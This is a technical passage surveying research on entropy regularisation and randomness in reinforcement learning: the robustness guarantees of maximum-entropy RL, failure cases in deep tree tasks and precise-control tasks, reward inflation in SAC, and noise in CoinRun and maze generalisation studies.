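The left side is the MaxEnt objective. The right side is the agent's return when an adversary replaces the reward r(a) with r(a) − log q(a) and chooses q to minimise that return. The same policies maximise both. Eysenbach and Levine prove the same result for tasks with many steps (Theorem 5.2).

Take two actions with rewards of 2 and 1. If the agent always takes the first, the adversary can set q to 1 for that action, which leaves its reward at 2 and raises only the reward of the action the agent never takes. The MaxEnt policy takes the first action 73% of the time. The adversary's best reply is then to give both actions a reward of 2.31, so the agent's expected reward is at least 2.31.

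Eysenbach and Levine point out that, since −log q(a) is never negative, every reward function in the set gives each action at least its original reward. Unusually for an adversary, this one has to add reward and can only choose where it helps the agent least. Subtracting the same constant from all the rewards doesn't change which policy is best, so the MaxEnt policy is also the safest for a set shifted down in this way, which can include rewards lower than the originals. But it is not the safest against all such shifted sets at once.

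A higher temperature shrinks the set of reward functions open to the adversary. At temperature τ, the increases u(a) must satisfy Σ exp(−u(a)/τ) ≤ 1, so the adversary has to increase the rewards by more as τ rises. The guaranteed return therefore rises too. With rewards of 2 and 1, it is just above 2 when τ is near zero and 2.31 at τ = 1. At low temperatures the policy is robust to a great many reward functions, but only in the sense that the first action's reward is never below 2.

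Eysenbach and Levine also worked backwards from a list of rewards that the agent might face, and searched for a single MaxEnt RL reward function whose set would contain everything on the list. In problems with five actions and five possible reward functions, this gave 91% of the best achievable worst-case return, compared with 60% for choosing uniformly at random and 56% for optimising the lowest listed reward for each action. The method is constructive, unlike the proof for repeated attempts, but it needs the full list and optimises only for the worst case.

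### When the environment changes

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, studied changes in how the environment responds to actions, which is closer to the problem of an unfamiliar level. They also let the adversary choose the change based on the agent's policy.

The adversary replaces the transition rule T(s′ | s, a) with another rule T̃(s′ | s, a). The cost of the change in a state s that the agent visits is

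log Σ T(s′ | s, a) / T̃(s′ | s, a), summed over all actions a and next states s′.

The adversary uses a lot of its budget B if the new rule makes a formerly likely transition very unlikely. It can use at most B per episode on average, so it can make large changes in a few states or small ones in many. In one worked example, the state is a number, and the adversary adds noise to each move and shifts its outcome. The largest shift the budget allows grows roughly with the square root of B.

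To obtain a guarantee for a reward r, one has to train the agent on a different, pessimistic reward. For episodes of N steps, this is

r̄ = (1/N) log r(s, a) + the entropy of the next state, given s and a.

The original reward must be positive. The logarithm discourages strategies that depend on a few very large rewards, and the entropy term favours places where the outcome of a move is already uncertain, which the adversary can exploit less. Let J̄ be the agent's MaxEnt objective in the training environment with this reward. The agent's worst-case return, including its entropy bonus, is then at least N · exp(J̄) (Theorem 4.2).

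That formula cannot be right as it stands. In a task with one step, one state and two actions that each give a reward of 1, changing the transitions has no effect. An agent that flips a coin gets a return of 1, or 1.69 with its entropy bonus, but the formula gives a lower bound of 2. The proof drops a term of −B when it converts the limit on the adversary's budget into a penalty. With that term restored, the worst-case return is at least N · exp(J̄ − B), which is at most 1 in this example.

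If the budget is fixed, the corrected bound still gives a policy with more entropy a higher guaranteed return, as long as the policy doesn't lose too much reward. Eysenbach and Levine also show that the budget in their theorem grows with the policy's entropy, and they conclude that a larger entropy coefficient protects the agent against more disturbances. But the same extra entropy can either raise the guaranteed return against the same disturbances or extend the same guarantee to more disturbances, not both at once.

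The bound is also loose. Suppose an agent chooses between rewards of 10 and 1 at each of an episode's 100 steps, and its choices don't affect later steps. The pessimistic rewards differ by only (log 10)/100, or 0.023. The policy that maximises J̄ at τ = 1 therefore picks the better action only 51% of the time, which is too rarely for most people to want to deploy it for the sake of the guarantee.

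Eysenbach and Levine list other limitations. MaxEnt RL is robust only with respect to the related reward, not the one on which it trains. Computing the pessimistic reward requires knowing how unpredictable each transition is, unless all transitions are equally unpredictable. Researchers in robust control normally use different sets of disturbances, and MaxEnt RL may offer no protection against them.

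### What happened in simulated tasks

The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In one, Eysenbach and Levine trained a robot arm to push a puck to a goal with nothing in the way, using the same code with entropy coefficients of 0.01 and a negligible 0.00001. They then placed a barrier across the middle of the path. The agent with almost no entropy bonus always used the same route and nearly always hit the barrier. The agent trained with 0.01 had learned many routes and often got past.

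In a second test, they moved the puck partway through the episode. Agents trained with different entropy coefficients all did well when the puck wasn't moved, but only the agent with the largest coefficient did well when it was moved far. In a third test, an agent had to insert a peg into a hole, and an algorithm searched for the worst place to move the hole. Standard RL and MaxEnt RL both succeeded almost every time when the hole moved slightly. At 1.5 or 2 cm, only MaxEnt RL worked, and beyond that both failed.

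In a navigation task, the entropy bonus was compared with noise of constant size, the counterpart of epsilon-greedy noise for continuous movements. The agent had to cross a flat area while avoiding penalised regions. The MaxEnt agent moved almost deterministically near those regions and more randomly after passing them. When an L-shaped obstacle appeared, it often found a way round, while the standard agent always ran into it. Adding Gaussian noise to the standard agent's actions could also get it round the obstacle, but the noise pushed it into the penalised regions too.

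This is the clearest practical advantage of the entropy bonus over uniform noise, but it depends on the layout. The agent had met the costly regions in training, so it had learned where acting randomly was dangerous. The new obstacle lay where the agent was already acting randomly. If the obstacle had blocked the narrow stretch between the costly regions, the same policy would have had little randomness to help it.

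Eysenbach and Levine also compared MaxEnt RL with two methods designed for robustness that train the agent against an adversary. They tested the methods on simulated walking robots after changing the robots' mass. With a large entropy coefficient, MaxEnt RL was at least competitive, and it is much simpler. One of the adversarial methods did best on a hopping robot with a large mass when the method used a bigger neural network.

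Their test of changed rewards is weaker evidence. On four standard control tasks, they scored each agent under the worst reward in the set, r(s, a) − log π(a | s). On average, this is the agent's reward plus its entropy, which is almost exactly what MaxEnt RL was trained to maximise. Its success is a useful check that the training worked, but gives little evidence of how it would handle rewards that might change in practice.

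### Worst case and average case

These results concern the worst case, while the return in an epistemic POMDP is an average over the posterior. Eysenbach and Levine themselves say that research on generalisation looks at average performance in new environments, while robust RL looks at worst-case performance.

With the two cookie jars, a coin toss improved the worst case without lowering the average. In other cases, improving the worst case lowers the average. Suppose three routes lead to a goal, a barrier will block one of them, and the agent has one try. Choosing a route at random, with equal probability, succeeds two thirds of the time wherever the barrier is, which is the best possible guarantee. Now suppose the posterior gives a 90% chance that the barrier is on the first route and 5% for each of the others. Always taking the second route succeeds 95% of the time. Choosing at random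 is still the best policy in the worst case, but it succeeds only 67% of the time.

The pushing experiment resembles the worst case, because a barrier in the middle of the direct path does the most harm to an agent that always takes that path. The experiment shows that the MaxEnt agent had alternatives, but not how the two agents would compare if the barriers appeared at random and might leave the direct path clear.

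An engineer whose robot works beside people, or anyone else with good reason to fear the worst case, may accept lower average performance for a better worst-case guarantee. But that guarantee is not a reason to use entropy regularisation when the goal is the highest average score on new game levels.

### Planning with a wrong model

*Entropy-regularized Point-based Value Iteration* (Delecki, Wray and colleagues, 2024) tested the entropy bonus in small POMDPs and measured average returns. The agent computes its policy in advance from a complete model of the problem, including how likely each observation is, rather than learning by trial and error. While acting, it updates a belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given everything it has seen. Its policy therefore adapts to what it observes, and the experiment tests whether randomness helps an agent that has memory but plans with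 a faulty model.

The method adapts point-based value iteration, a standard planner that estimates the value of each action at a limited number of beliefs. The original planner takes the action with the highest value. The new version adds an entropy bonus at every step and chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ). Delecki and colleagues computed policies at 30 temperatures (τ) for each problem and tested them in versions of the problem that differed from the model.

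In the first problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors. The reward is −100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for opening the other door and −1 for listening. In the model, the agent hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. In the second problem, the agent crosses a grid to a goal with a reward of 1, by either a short path between cells with a reward of −1 or a longer, safer path. Every move succeeds in the model, but in the tests the agent sometimes slipped and stayed where it was. The table shows the largest gain in average return over the original planner at any of the 30 temperatures.

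| Problem | Model | Test | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | hears correctly 85% of the time | 90% | 0.0 |
| | | 70% | 11.81 |
| | | 60% | 22.62 |
| Grid | never slips | slips 10% of the time | 0.03 |
| | | 30% | 0.09 |
| | | 50% | 0.06 |

The best temperatures were around 1 for the tiger and 0.02 for the grid. With an accurate model, the entropy bonus could at best match the original planner, and at high temperatures the agent acted almost uniformly at random and did much worse. The gains in the table are optimistic because they come from picking the best temperature after seeing the test results. An engineer who doesn't know how the model is wrong has to choose the temperature without those results.

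In the grid, the agent fails in a similar way to a memoryless agent, even though it has a belief to update. It observes only whether it is in an ordinary cell, a costly cell or the goal, and its model rules out slipping. After a slip, it believes it is one cell further on than it is, and its observations don't correct the error while it remains in ordinary cells. If it follows a fixed plan, it may then turn too early and enter a costly cell. The entropy bonus made the agent use the safer path some of the time.

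The benefit in the tiger problem probably has more to do with caution. Under the model, an agent that has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other is 97% sure where it is, and opening the other door earns 6.7 on average. If its hearing is right only 60% of the time, the true probability is 69%, and opening the door loses 24 on average. A policy with an entropy bonus sometimes listens again instead of opening the door, which helps because the original policy is overconfident. An agent that knew how poor its hearing was could, without any randomness, wait for a lead of six sounds, the smallest lead at which opening a door has a positive expected reward.

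## How can the same randomness fail catastrophically?

In most of the cases so far, a random move has led to only one wrong guess or one more trip. It does far more damage in a task that needs a long run of correct moves, where a single slip sends the agent back to the start. Ghosh and colleagues use such a task to prove that an agent that acts randomly everywhere can lose almost all of the return it would earn by acting randomly only in the right place.

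Proposition B.4 concerns everywhere-stochastic policies, whose entropy exceeds some fixed positive floor in every state. For any floor that a policy can meet, however low, and any positive fraction c, however small, there is an epistemic POMDP whose best memoryless policy is stochastic, but in which every memoryless policy that stays above the floor closes less than a fraction c of the gap between uniform guessing and that best policy.

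In the examples with "stay" and "switch", a different deterministic policy fixed the failure. Here every deterministic memoryless policy also fails, so the agent needs some randomness.

### Two trees with the goal on opposite sides

The agent starts at the top of a binary tree and chooses left or right n times, ending at one of 2ⁿ places at the bottom. One of these is the goal. Reaching it earns 1 and ends the episode, while reaching any other place earns nothing and returns the agent to the top. The goal is at the far left in the first of two possible trees and at the far right in the second, and each tree has posterior probability one half. The agent can see where it is but not which tree it is in.

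Let q be the chance of reaching the goal in one pass from top to bottom, and let g = γⁿ be the discount over a pass. The agent either succeeds or starts again from the same position, so its return J satisfies

J = g · (q + (1 − q) J), which gives J(q) = 1 / (1 + (1 − g)/(gq)).

This function rises with q, but more and more slowly. An agent therefore does better with a moderate chance of success in both trees than with a high chance in one and a low chance in the other.

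Any memoryless policy has some chance q₁ of success in the first tree and q₂ in the second. The agent must go left at the top to reach the far left and right to reach the far right, so q₁ + q₂ cannot exceed 1. Because J flattens out, the average of J(q₁) and J(q₂) is at most J(½). The policy that reaches this bound chooses left or right with equal probability at the top, then keeps going left in the left half of the tree and right in the right half. The best memoryless policy is therefore random in one state and deterministic in all the others it visits.

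An everywhere-stochastic policy can't do this. With two actions, an entropy floor means that each action has at least some probability β in every state. If β is 5%, for example, the entropy is at least 0.20, compared with a maximum of 0.69. After the first move, the agent must then avoid a slip at each of the n − 1 lower levels, and its chance of taking the right action at any one of them is at most 1 − β. This gives

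q₁ + q₂ ≤ (1 − β)ⁿ⁻¹.

Ghosh and colleagues write the bound as if the success chance in each tree were at most ½(1 − β)ⁿ⁻¹. That limit applies only to the average over the two trees, since a policy that nearly always goes left at the top can exceed it in the first tree. The bound still holds because J flattens, which limits the average return to J(½(1 − β)ⁿ⁻¹).

The last step compares the two returns. With x = (1 − g)/g,

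- the best memoryless policy earns 1 / (1 + 2x),
- an everywhere-stochastic policy earns at most 1 / (1 + 2x/(1 − β)ⁿ⁻¹).

As the tree gets deeper, x grows without limit and the 1 in each denominator becomes negligible. The ratio of the second return to the first then approaches (1 − β)ⁿ⁻¹, which shrinks to zero. Subtracting the return of uniform guessing from both returns makes the ratio even smaller, so it falls below c once the tree is deep enough.

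### How deep the tree has to be

The proof doesn't show how quickly the damage builds up. The table gives returns calculated from the construction for γ = 0.99. The everywhere-stochastic policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at the top level and has a 5% chance of taking a wrong action at every lower level.

| Policy | n = 10 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive: try one side, then the other | 0.86 | 0.49 |
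| Best memoryless | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Everywhere-stochastic, 5% wrong | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Best deterministic memoryless | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Uniform guessing | 0.009 | almost 0 |

With ten levels the noise does little harm. The agent gets through the lower levels without a slip 63% of the time, and it closes about 91% of the gap between uniform guessing and the best memoryless policy. With 50 levels it avoids a slip only 8% of the time and needs about 25 passes on average to reach the goal, compared with 2 for the best memoryless policy. It closes 13% of the gap with 50 levels and less than 1% with 100.

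The deterministic policy reaches the goal on its first pass in one tree and never reaches it in the other. Its performance declines with depth only because of discounting. From n = 23 onwards, it outperforms the everywhere-stochastic policy, so adding this much noise to help a stuck agent would worsen its performance.

### Noise around a policy that has already been trained

The table overstates how much the noise helps, because the noisy policy starts with a fair coin toss and is already set to go the correct way afterwards. A standard algorithm would instead learn the best policy for one of the trees. Suppose it learns to go left everywhere, and someone adds epsilon-greedy noise with ε = 0.1. Half of the random actions are "left", so the agent goes right only 5% of the time.

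At n = 10 this agent earns 0.42, down from 0.45 without noise. In the first tree it now misses the goal on 40% of its passes. In the second it would have to go right ten times in a row by accident to reach the goal, which happens about once in ten trillion passes. Every positive ε gives a lower return than no noise.

The result depends on what the agent does in the right half of the tree. The agent learns nothing about this from training in the first tree, because every route through the right half leads back to the top without reward, so all the actions there have the same value. Suppose the agent happens to prefer "right" in all nine states along the right-hand edge. One accidental move at the top then usually takes it all the way to the far right, and ε = 0.1 gives a return of 0.54. No other value of ε would do noticeably better, and the best memoryless policy earns 0.83. An agent that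 breaks ties at random has these preferences one time in 512.

The entropy bonus removes even this chance of luck. Where actions have equal values, a MaxEnt policy chooses uniformly, so an agent trained in the first tree moves at random through the right half, where it should be deterministic, and reaches the far right on one visit in 512. At a low temperature it also goes left at the top almost every time, although that is the one state where it should toss a coin. In this calculation no temperature gives a higher return than 0.45.

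According to Ghosh and colleagues, the failure occurs because both fixes set the amount of randomness without using the posterior. In their example, the ideal maze-solving agent acts deterministically in mazes like those it trained on and explores at random in mazes where it is unsure.

### What the theorem does not cover

With γ fixed, returns are low in deep trees whatever the policy. The best memoryless policy earns 0.43 at n = 50, 0.22 at n = 100 and about 0.003 at n = 500. By the theorem, the noisy agent loses nearly all of this return, but the amount lost is tiny when n is large.

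For the loss to stay large in absolute terms, γ has to rise with n. If γⁿ stays at 0.9, the best memoryless policy earns 0.82 and the deterministic one 0.45 at every depth. The agent with 5% noise earns 0.27 at n = 50 and 0.03 at n = 100. But if γ rises so quickly that 25 wasted passes barely reduce the reward, the noisy agent also earns nearly 1. The theorem therefore matters most in tasks with a deadline that allows a few attempts but not dozens.

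It also relies on slips having severe consequences. If a wrong move only sent the agent back up one level, an agent with 5% noise would need about 55 steps to get through 50 levels. In a video game, stepping the wrong way in a corridor is usually a small setback like this, while falling off a ledge is like a wrong move in the tree.

The theorem's application to entropy regularisation needs more care. Ghosh and colleagues present the result as a failure of techniques like MaxEnt RL, but the proof covers only policies with an entropy floor, and no single floor holds for MaxEnt RL across all tasks. By the formula for MaxEnt policies, the chance of taking the worse of two actions whose values differ by Δ is

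1 / (1 + exp(Δ/τ)).

When Δ = 1, the chance of a wrong move is 0.27 at τ = 1 but only 0.00005 at τ = 0.1. The agent therefore has less than an even chance of making three correct moves in a row at τ = 1, while at τ = 0.1 its chance of making only correct moves stays above one half for about 15,000 moves. If the temperature is fixed and the differences in value have an upper limit, the chance of a wrong move cannot fall below some positive minimum, so the agent will still fail in a deep enough tree. But that tree may have to be deeper than any task of practical interest.

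*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves a general version of this point for known, fully observed MDPs. Earlier work had shown that the reward lost to entropy regularisation is at most proportional to τ. Müller and Cayci show that the loss shrinks exponentially in 1/τ, at a rate that depends on the problem, and that this rate is essentially the best possible. For a single choice between two actions whose values differ by 1, the older bound allows a loss of 0.07 at τ = 0.1, while the actual loss is 0.00005.

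Their result means that a low temperature does little harm when the agent knows its environment. A low temperature doesn't help an agent in one of the two trees, because as τ falls the policy approaches the deterministic one learned in training, which has a return of 0.45. The temperature also has to be low relative to the differences between the values of the agent's actions. In the tree with ten levels, these values differ by only about 0.09, even though the reward for the goal is 1, because the trained agent wastes only one pass when it takes a wrong turn.

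### Confidence in unfamiliar states

Entropy regularisation can also fail by adding too little randomness. This happened to the agent that was stuck at a wall and whose learned values clearly favoured the wrong move. At τ = 0.1 and with a value difference of 1, such an agent repeats the move about 22,000 times on average before trying anything else. The theorem doesn't apply to this agent because its behaviour is hardly random.

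The evidence on how often agents are confident in unfamiliar states is mixed. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) examined agents that act on the predictions of a learned model of their environment. When something unexpected happened, the model's predictions diverged from what the agent observed, but the policy's entropy was only weakly related to the size of this divergence. The paper concludes that the policy alone may not be enough to detect that something new has occurred.

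Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They found policy entropy highly competitive with the best general methods for classifying states as familiar or unfamiliar in procedurally generated environments.

The two findings are compatible because detecting an unfamiliar state is much easier than acting sensibly in it. Suppose an agent picks its most likely action 99.9% of the time in familiar states and 99% of the time in unfamiliar ones. A classifier could use the policy's entropy to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar states perfectly. But if the most likely action is wrong, the agent still repeats it about a hundred times on average before trying another. Sedlmeier and colleagues' result suggests that policies can contain useful information about which states are unfamiliar, but it doesn't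 show that sampling from those policies helps an agent recover when its most likely action is wrong.

### When the bonus makes the agent prefer the wrong course

Noise in the trees does harm when the agent acts, but an entropy bonus can also do harm earlier, by changing which course of action the agent prefers. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, studied this in control tasks that require a series of precise actions. The agent trained and acted in the same environment, so unfamiliar levels did not contribute to the failure.

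In their small example, the agent first chooses between a good state and a bad one. Each action is a number between −1 and 1, and a negative first action leads to the good state, while any other leads to the bad one. In the good state, an action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns a reward of 1 and any other action earns −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The best policy is therefore to go to the good state and then choose a number near zero.

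With an entropy bonus at τ = 1, the bad state looks better than the good one. For a continuous choice, the entropy of a uniform distribution is the logarithm of its width, which can be negative. In the bad state the agent can use the full range, of width 2, so the state is worth −1 + log 2 = −0.31. In the good state it must keep to a range of width 0.2, so the state is worth 1 + log 0.2 = −0.61. The good state's reward is higher by 2, but its entropy is lower by 2.3. After discounting at γ = 0.99, the bad state is worth −0.304 and the good state −0.603.

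The exact MaxEnt policy would choose the bad state 57% of the time. The trained agent, which used soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular MaxEnt algorithm for continuous control, almost always chose it. This was probably in part because its policy was a single bell curve, which couldn't spread evenly over two separate ranges. Zhang and colleagues ran proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, without an entropy bonus, and that agent learned to choose the good state.

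In this example, the problem disappears when τ is below about 0.87. Zhang and colleagues point out that a trap exists at every positive temperature if the bad state's reward is close enough to the good one's. But at low temperatures the agent can't lose much reward this way. At τ = 0.1, the bad state's reward would have to be at least 0.77 to attract the agent, so the agent would lose at most 0.23. The loss is large only if the temperature is high, the range of good actions is very narrow or the agent faces many such choices.

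Their main theorem allows for all of these. It adds an extra state after a chosen decision in any MDP with continuous actions. Some actions in the extra state let the agent continue as before, while the others end the episode. Adjusting how many actions are safe and the reward for ending the episode can make the MaxEnt policy at the original decision arbitrarily bad without changing the policy that earns the most reward. Doing this throughout the MDP can make the MaxEnt policy match the worst policy in the original MDP. More training wouldn't help, since the theorem describes the policy at convergence.

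Like the proof with two trees, this shows what can happen in a task built for the purpose. The proof makes the range of safe actions as narrow as it needs to, and it can separate two actions only if they lead to different places. The experiments are better evidence that the problem occurs in practice. SAC did worse than PPO on three tasks:

- steering a wheeled vehicle along a curved track at high speed,
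- flying a quadrotor along a path by setting the speed of each of its four rotors,
- coordinating the eight leg joints of a small four-legged robot.

The quadrotor gives the most informative comparison. In a simplified version, where two of the rotors were fixed and the agent controlled only thrust and pitch, SAC learned to fly well. In the realistic version, SAC always failed, while PPO could succeed. The realistic version also has more actions to learn, so the need for precision may not be the only reason SAC failed.

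To see whether entropy was responsible, Zhang and colleagues trained a second set of value estimates on SAC's own experience, without the entropy bonus. In one state where the vehicle was about to leave the track, the estimates with the bonus were higher for driving further off the track, because the states there allowed a lot of randomness. The estimates without the bonus were higher for steering back and braking, as PPO had learned to do. SAC's data therefore contained the information needed to choose the better action, but the bonus obscured it.

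A modified algorithm, SAC-AdaEnt, compares the two sets of estimates in each state and uses the set without the bonus when they differ strongly. The table shows the average return and standard deviation for each algorithm, including a version of SAC that adjusts its temperature automatically. Hopper is a standard task with a simulated one-legged robot, and SAC does well on it.

| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
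|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, τ = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic τ | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The improvement on the quadrotor is convincing because the average loss fell by about half and the results became much more consistent. On the vehicle, the improvement is smaller than the spread between runs. Automatic tuning helped the vehicle but made the quadrotor worse, perhaps because it applies one temperature to every state. Soft Q-learning, a different MaxEnt algorithm, also did badly on both tasks and improved with the same modification, so the problem isn't specific to SAC.

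This comparison is better evidence about entropy than the one with PPO, because PPO differs from SAC in many other ways. Zhang and colleagues don't recommend SAC-AdaEnt for general use, because comparing two sets of values across all possible actions is unrealistic when there are many actions. SAC-AdaEnt also responds to disagreement between the two estimates, which is not the same as uncertainty about the environment.

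The bonus helped on three other tasks. In one, a wall stood between the agent and the goal. PPO learned to stop in front of the wall, where it had already collected some reward for getting closer, and its policy became less random until it couldn't escape. SAC found the way round. On Hopper, SAC tried a risky forward lean that looked like a mistake according to the values it had learned so far but led to better results later. Whether the distortion helps depends on whether the agent can recover from the actions it encourages.

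### A reward for not finishing

The bonus can also change which episode length earns the agent the most reward. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, call this reward inflation. SAC adds the bonus at every step until the episode ends, so if the entropy is positive, an agent that finishes the task gives up future bonuses.

Their simplest example is a chain of five positions. The agent starts at one end, loses 0.05 in reward per step and finishes at the other end. At each step it chooses a number between −1 and 1, and only numbers from 0.8 upwards move it towards the finish. An untrained agent that picks uniformly has an entropy of about 0.7, so with a temperature of τ = 0.2 it collects a bonus of 0.14 per step. This leaves a net gain of 0.09 per step, which gives it an incentive not to finish. In the experiment, SAC with this fixed temperature made hardly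 any progress. With a temperature that fell during training, it eventually succeeded every time but took longer to learn than versions without the problem.

The binary trees have the same weakness. An agent that trains in the first tree at γ = 0.99 and wanders forever can collect entropy bonuses worth up to τ log 2/(1 − γ), about 69τ. That maximum equals the reward for reaching the goal when τ = 0.0144, whatever the depth of the tree. At that temperature the MaxEnt policy is uniform in every state, and at higher temperatures the agent avoids the goal. The change is abrupt, since with ten levels and τ = 0.01 the agent still goes left at the top 93% of the time.

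A temperature of 0.1 looked harmless in the calculation with a value difference of 1, but that calculation treated the values as fixed. In a long task, the values include future entropy bonuses, which can outweigh the reward even at a temperature that would barely affect a single decision.

The same thing happened in a more natural task, in which a two-legged robot earns up to 300 for walking to a distant point and loses 100 if it falls. After about a million steps of training, SAC's robot began doing the splits. It stayed in place without falling, so it collected entropy bonuses until the episode reached its time limit. By two million steps, automatic tuning had reduced the bonus to almost nothing, but the robot was still struggling to unlearn the habit. Lowering the temperature later in training may therefore not undo what the agent has learned from a high temperature.

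The entropy bonus can also give the agent a reason to end an episode early, because entropy can be negative when actions are continuous. With a finite set of actions, as in most video games, entropy is never negative, so the bonus can only favour longer episodes. If the task never ends, a constant bonus doesn't change which policy is best. Yu and colleagues confirmed this in a version of the chain without a finish, where all the methods did equally well.

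They tested two remedies, SACZero and SACLite. SACZero subtracts the running average of the bonus, so the bonus for an extra step averages zero. SACLite removes the bonus from the estimates of future return. It still rewards the policy for being random in the current state, but the agent no longer seeks out states where it can be random later. SAC-AdaEnt makes a similar change, but only in states where the two sets of value estimates disagree.

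SACLite was consistently among the best methods on the walking tasks. SAC was also much worse than SACLite on two tasks where a robot arm moves objects, even though these tasks had no natural end and so should have been free of reward inflation. Yu and colleagues suggest that a bonus that keeps changing during training makes the values harder to learn, and that it can distract the agent from the task even when its average is zero. The distortion doesn't appear on every task, though. The three methods performed about the same on four standard locomotion tasks, and SACLite was much better on three of eight further control tasks and about equal on the rest.

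The distinction matters for judging experiments on unfamiliar game levels, because many of them use PPO. PPO normally applies entropy only to the current choice, as SACLite does, so its entropy coefficient doesn't reward the agent for prolonging the game. The coefficient does make the policy more random, and the argument about the two trees still applies if that randomness stays above some minimum.

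Removing the future bonus might also have removed the robustness that Eysenbach and Levine found in MaxEnt agents. Yu and colleagues tested this on a similar navigation task, in which an L-shaped obstacle appeared only after training. Over 500 episodes, SAC had an average return of 9.46 and SACLite 9.68. The best possible return without the obstacle was about 10.3. In this task, at least, being random in the current state was enough to get round the obstacle, without a reward for future randomness.

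## Does noise during training help agents on unseen levels?

Training with noise might help an agent on new levels even if it later acts without randomness. In 2019 this looked promising, largely because of experiments with a game called CoinRun.

### More noise in CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2019) introduced CoinRun, a platform game built to measure how well agents cope with new levels. A program generates each level from a random seed. The character starts at the far left, and the only reward is a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle is fatal. The agent has 1,000 time steps to reach the coin and no memory of what it tried earlier.

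After training on 500 levels with the standard settings, PPO agents solved 99% of those levels but only 80% of new ones. Cobbe and colleagues then tested the two fixes separately, adding epsilon-greedy noise in one set of runs and changing the size of PPO's entropy bonus in the other. Because more noise slowed learning, they trained the agents for 512 million steps, with three runs per setting.

More noise of either kind improved the results on new levels, and by about the same amount. The improvement was larger than they got from any of four methods borrowed from image recognition:

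- L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights in the network,
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training,
- data augmentation, which here covered parts of the picture with coloured rectangles,
- batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network.

The standard agent already had an entropy bonus of 0.01, so the experiment only compares higher and lower levels of randomness. Dropout is a fairer comparison than L2 regularisation, because the dropout agents trained for the full 512 million steps and the L2 agents for only 256 million.

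Cobbe and colleagues describe epsilon-greedy noise as a change to the environment, but they don't say whether it stayed on in the test levels. If the noise stayed on, part of the improvement could have come from random moves that freed stuck agents during the test. The entropy bonus could have helped in the same way if the agents sampled their actions.

Moving at random also works unusually well in CoinRun. Kanagawa and Kaneko (2019), in *Rogue-Gym*, found that choosing at random between moving right and jumping right completes about 62% of the levels. An agent trained on 100 levels solved only 67% of new ones. When an agent stalls in front of a box, a random jump to the right may well be enough to get it past. Cobbe and colleagues expected the benefit of noise to vary a lot between games, and to be smaller in games that are already unpredictable.

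Training on more levels greatly improved test performance. With the usual entropy bonus of 0.01 and no other added noise, it rose from 80% with 500 training levels to 85% with 1,000, 91% with 2,000 and 98% with 16,000. The agent therefore mostly lacked knowledge that it could learn from more levels.

Data augmentation, batch normalisation and L2 regularisation worked slightly better together than alone, but Cobbe and colleagues had little success adding epsilon-greedy noise or a high entropy bonus to other methods. They could not identify why.

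### Mazes that agents memorised anyway

A year earlier, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) had reached a much more negative conclusion about noise in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents moved around a small maze containing two objects worth 1 each and two worth −1 each. Reaching a key added 0.1 and ended the episode, so the highest possible score was 2.1. Agents lost 0.01 each time they bumped into a wall and 1 if they failed to reach the key within 200 steps.

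To measure how much the agents could memorise, they also trained some in mazes with scrambled rewards, where each object's reward had a 50% chance of changing sign. The scrambling was fixed for each level, so an agent could memorise it, but nothing it learned about the rewards would apply to other levels. The table gives average rewards in the simplest maze, an empty room of 9 by 9 squares.

| Training levels | Normal: training | Normal: test | Scrambled: training | Scrambled: test |
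|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

Zhang and colleagues found that agents could memorise the arbitrary rewards of 1,000 levels almost perfectly, even though the agents sampled their actions and trained with an entropy bonus, whose coefficient ranged from 0.0001 to 0.05. The results may understate what a large bonus can do, because Zhang and colleagues ran 20 agents for each setting and reported the three with the highest training rewards. This selection probably favours agents that memorise well and act less randomly.

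They then added two more sources of randomness. With sticky actions, the game repeats the agent's previous action with probability 0.25 instead of carrying out the new one. With random starts, the agent begins each episode on a random square. Training with either or both improved the test scores a little, but in the simplest maze the agents still learned the scrambled levels almost perfectly. Using both made memorising harder in a larger room with obstacles, but not in a maze of tunnels.

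Sticky actions repeat the agent's previous action, so unlike epsilon-greedy noise, they can't help an agent that is stuck because it keeps choosing the same move. The weak results for sticky actions therefore don't rule out a larger benefit from random actions.

Many researchers at the time checked for memorisation by adding sticky actions or random starts to an agent's training levels. Zhang and colleagues showed that agents could pass this check and still fail on new levels. One agent, trained on ten tunnel mazes, handled a familiar maze well with sticky actions on. If a repeated move pushed it off course, it stepped back and carried on. But it failed completely when it started the same maze from a different square.

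On a new maze, this agent picked up one object near its starting point, then stayed in that corner until time ran out. Judging by its score, it walked into walls about 48 times. It sampled its actions, so it didn't repeat one move endlessly, but it still didn't get out. Zhang and colleagues chose these episodes as illustrations, and a single episode can go badly by chance. Still, this one shows that a stochastic policy can get just as stuck as a deterministic one.

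Noise improved test scores in both the mazes and CoinRun, so the two results are consistent. It looked like a success in CoinRun because it did better than the alternatives, but like a failure in the mazes because a large gap remained between scores on training and test levels.

### When random policies did better, and when they didn't

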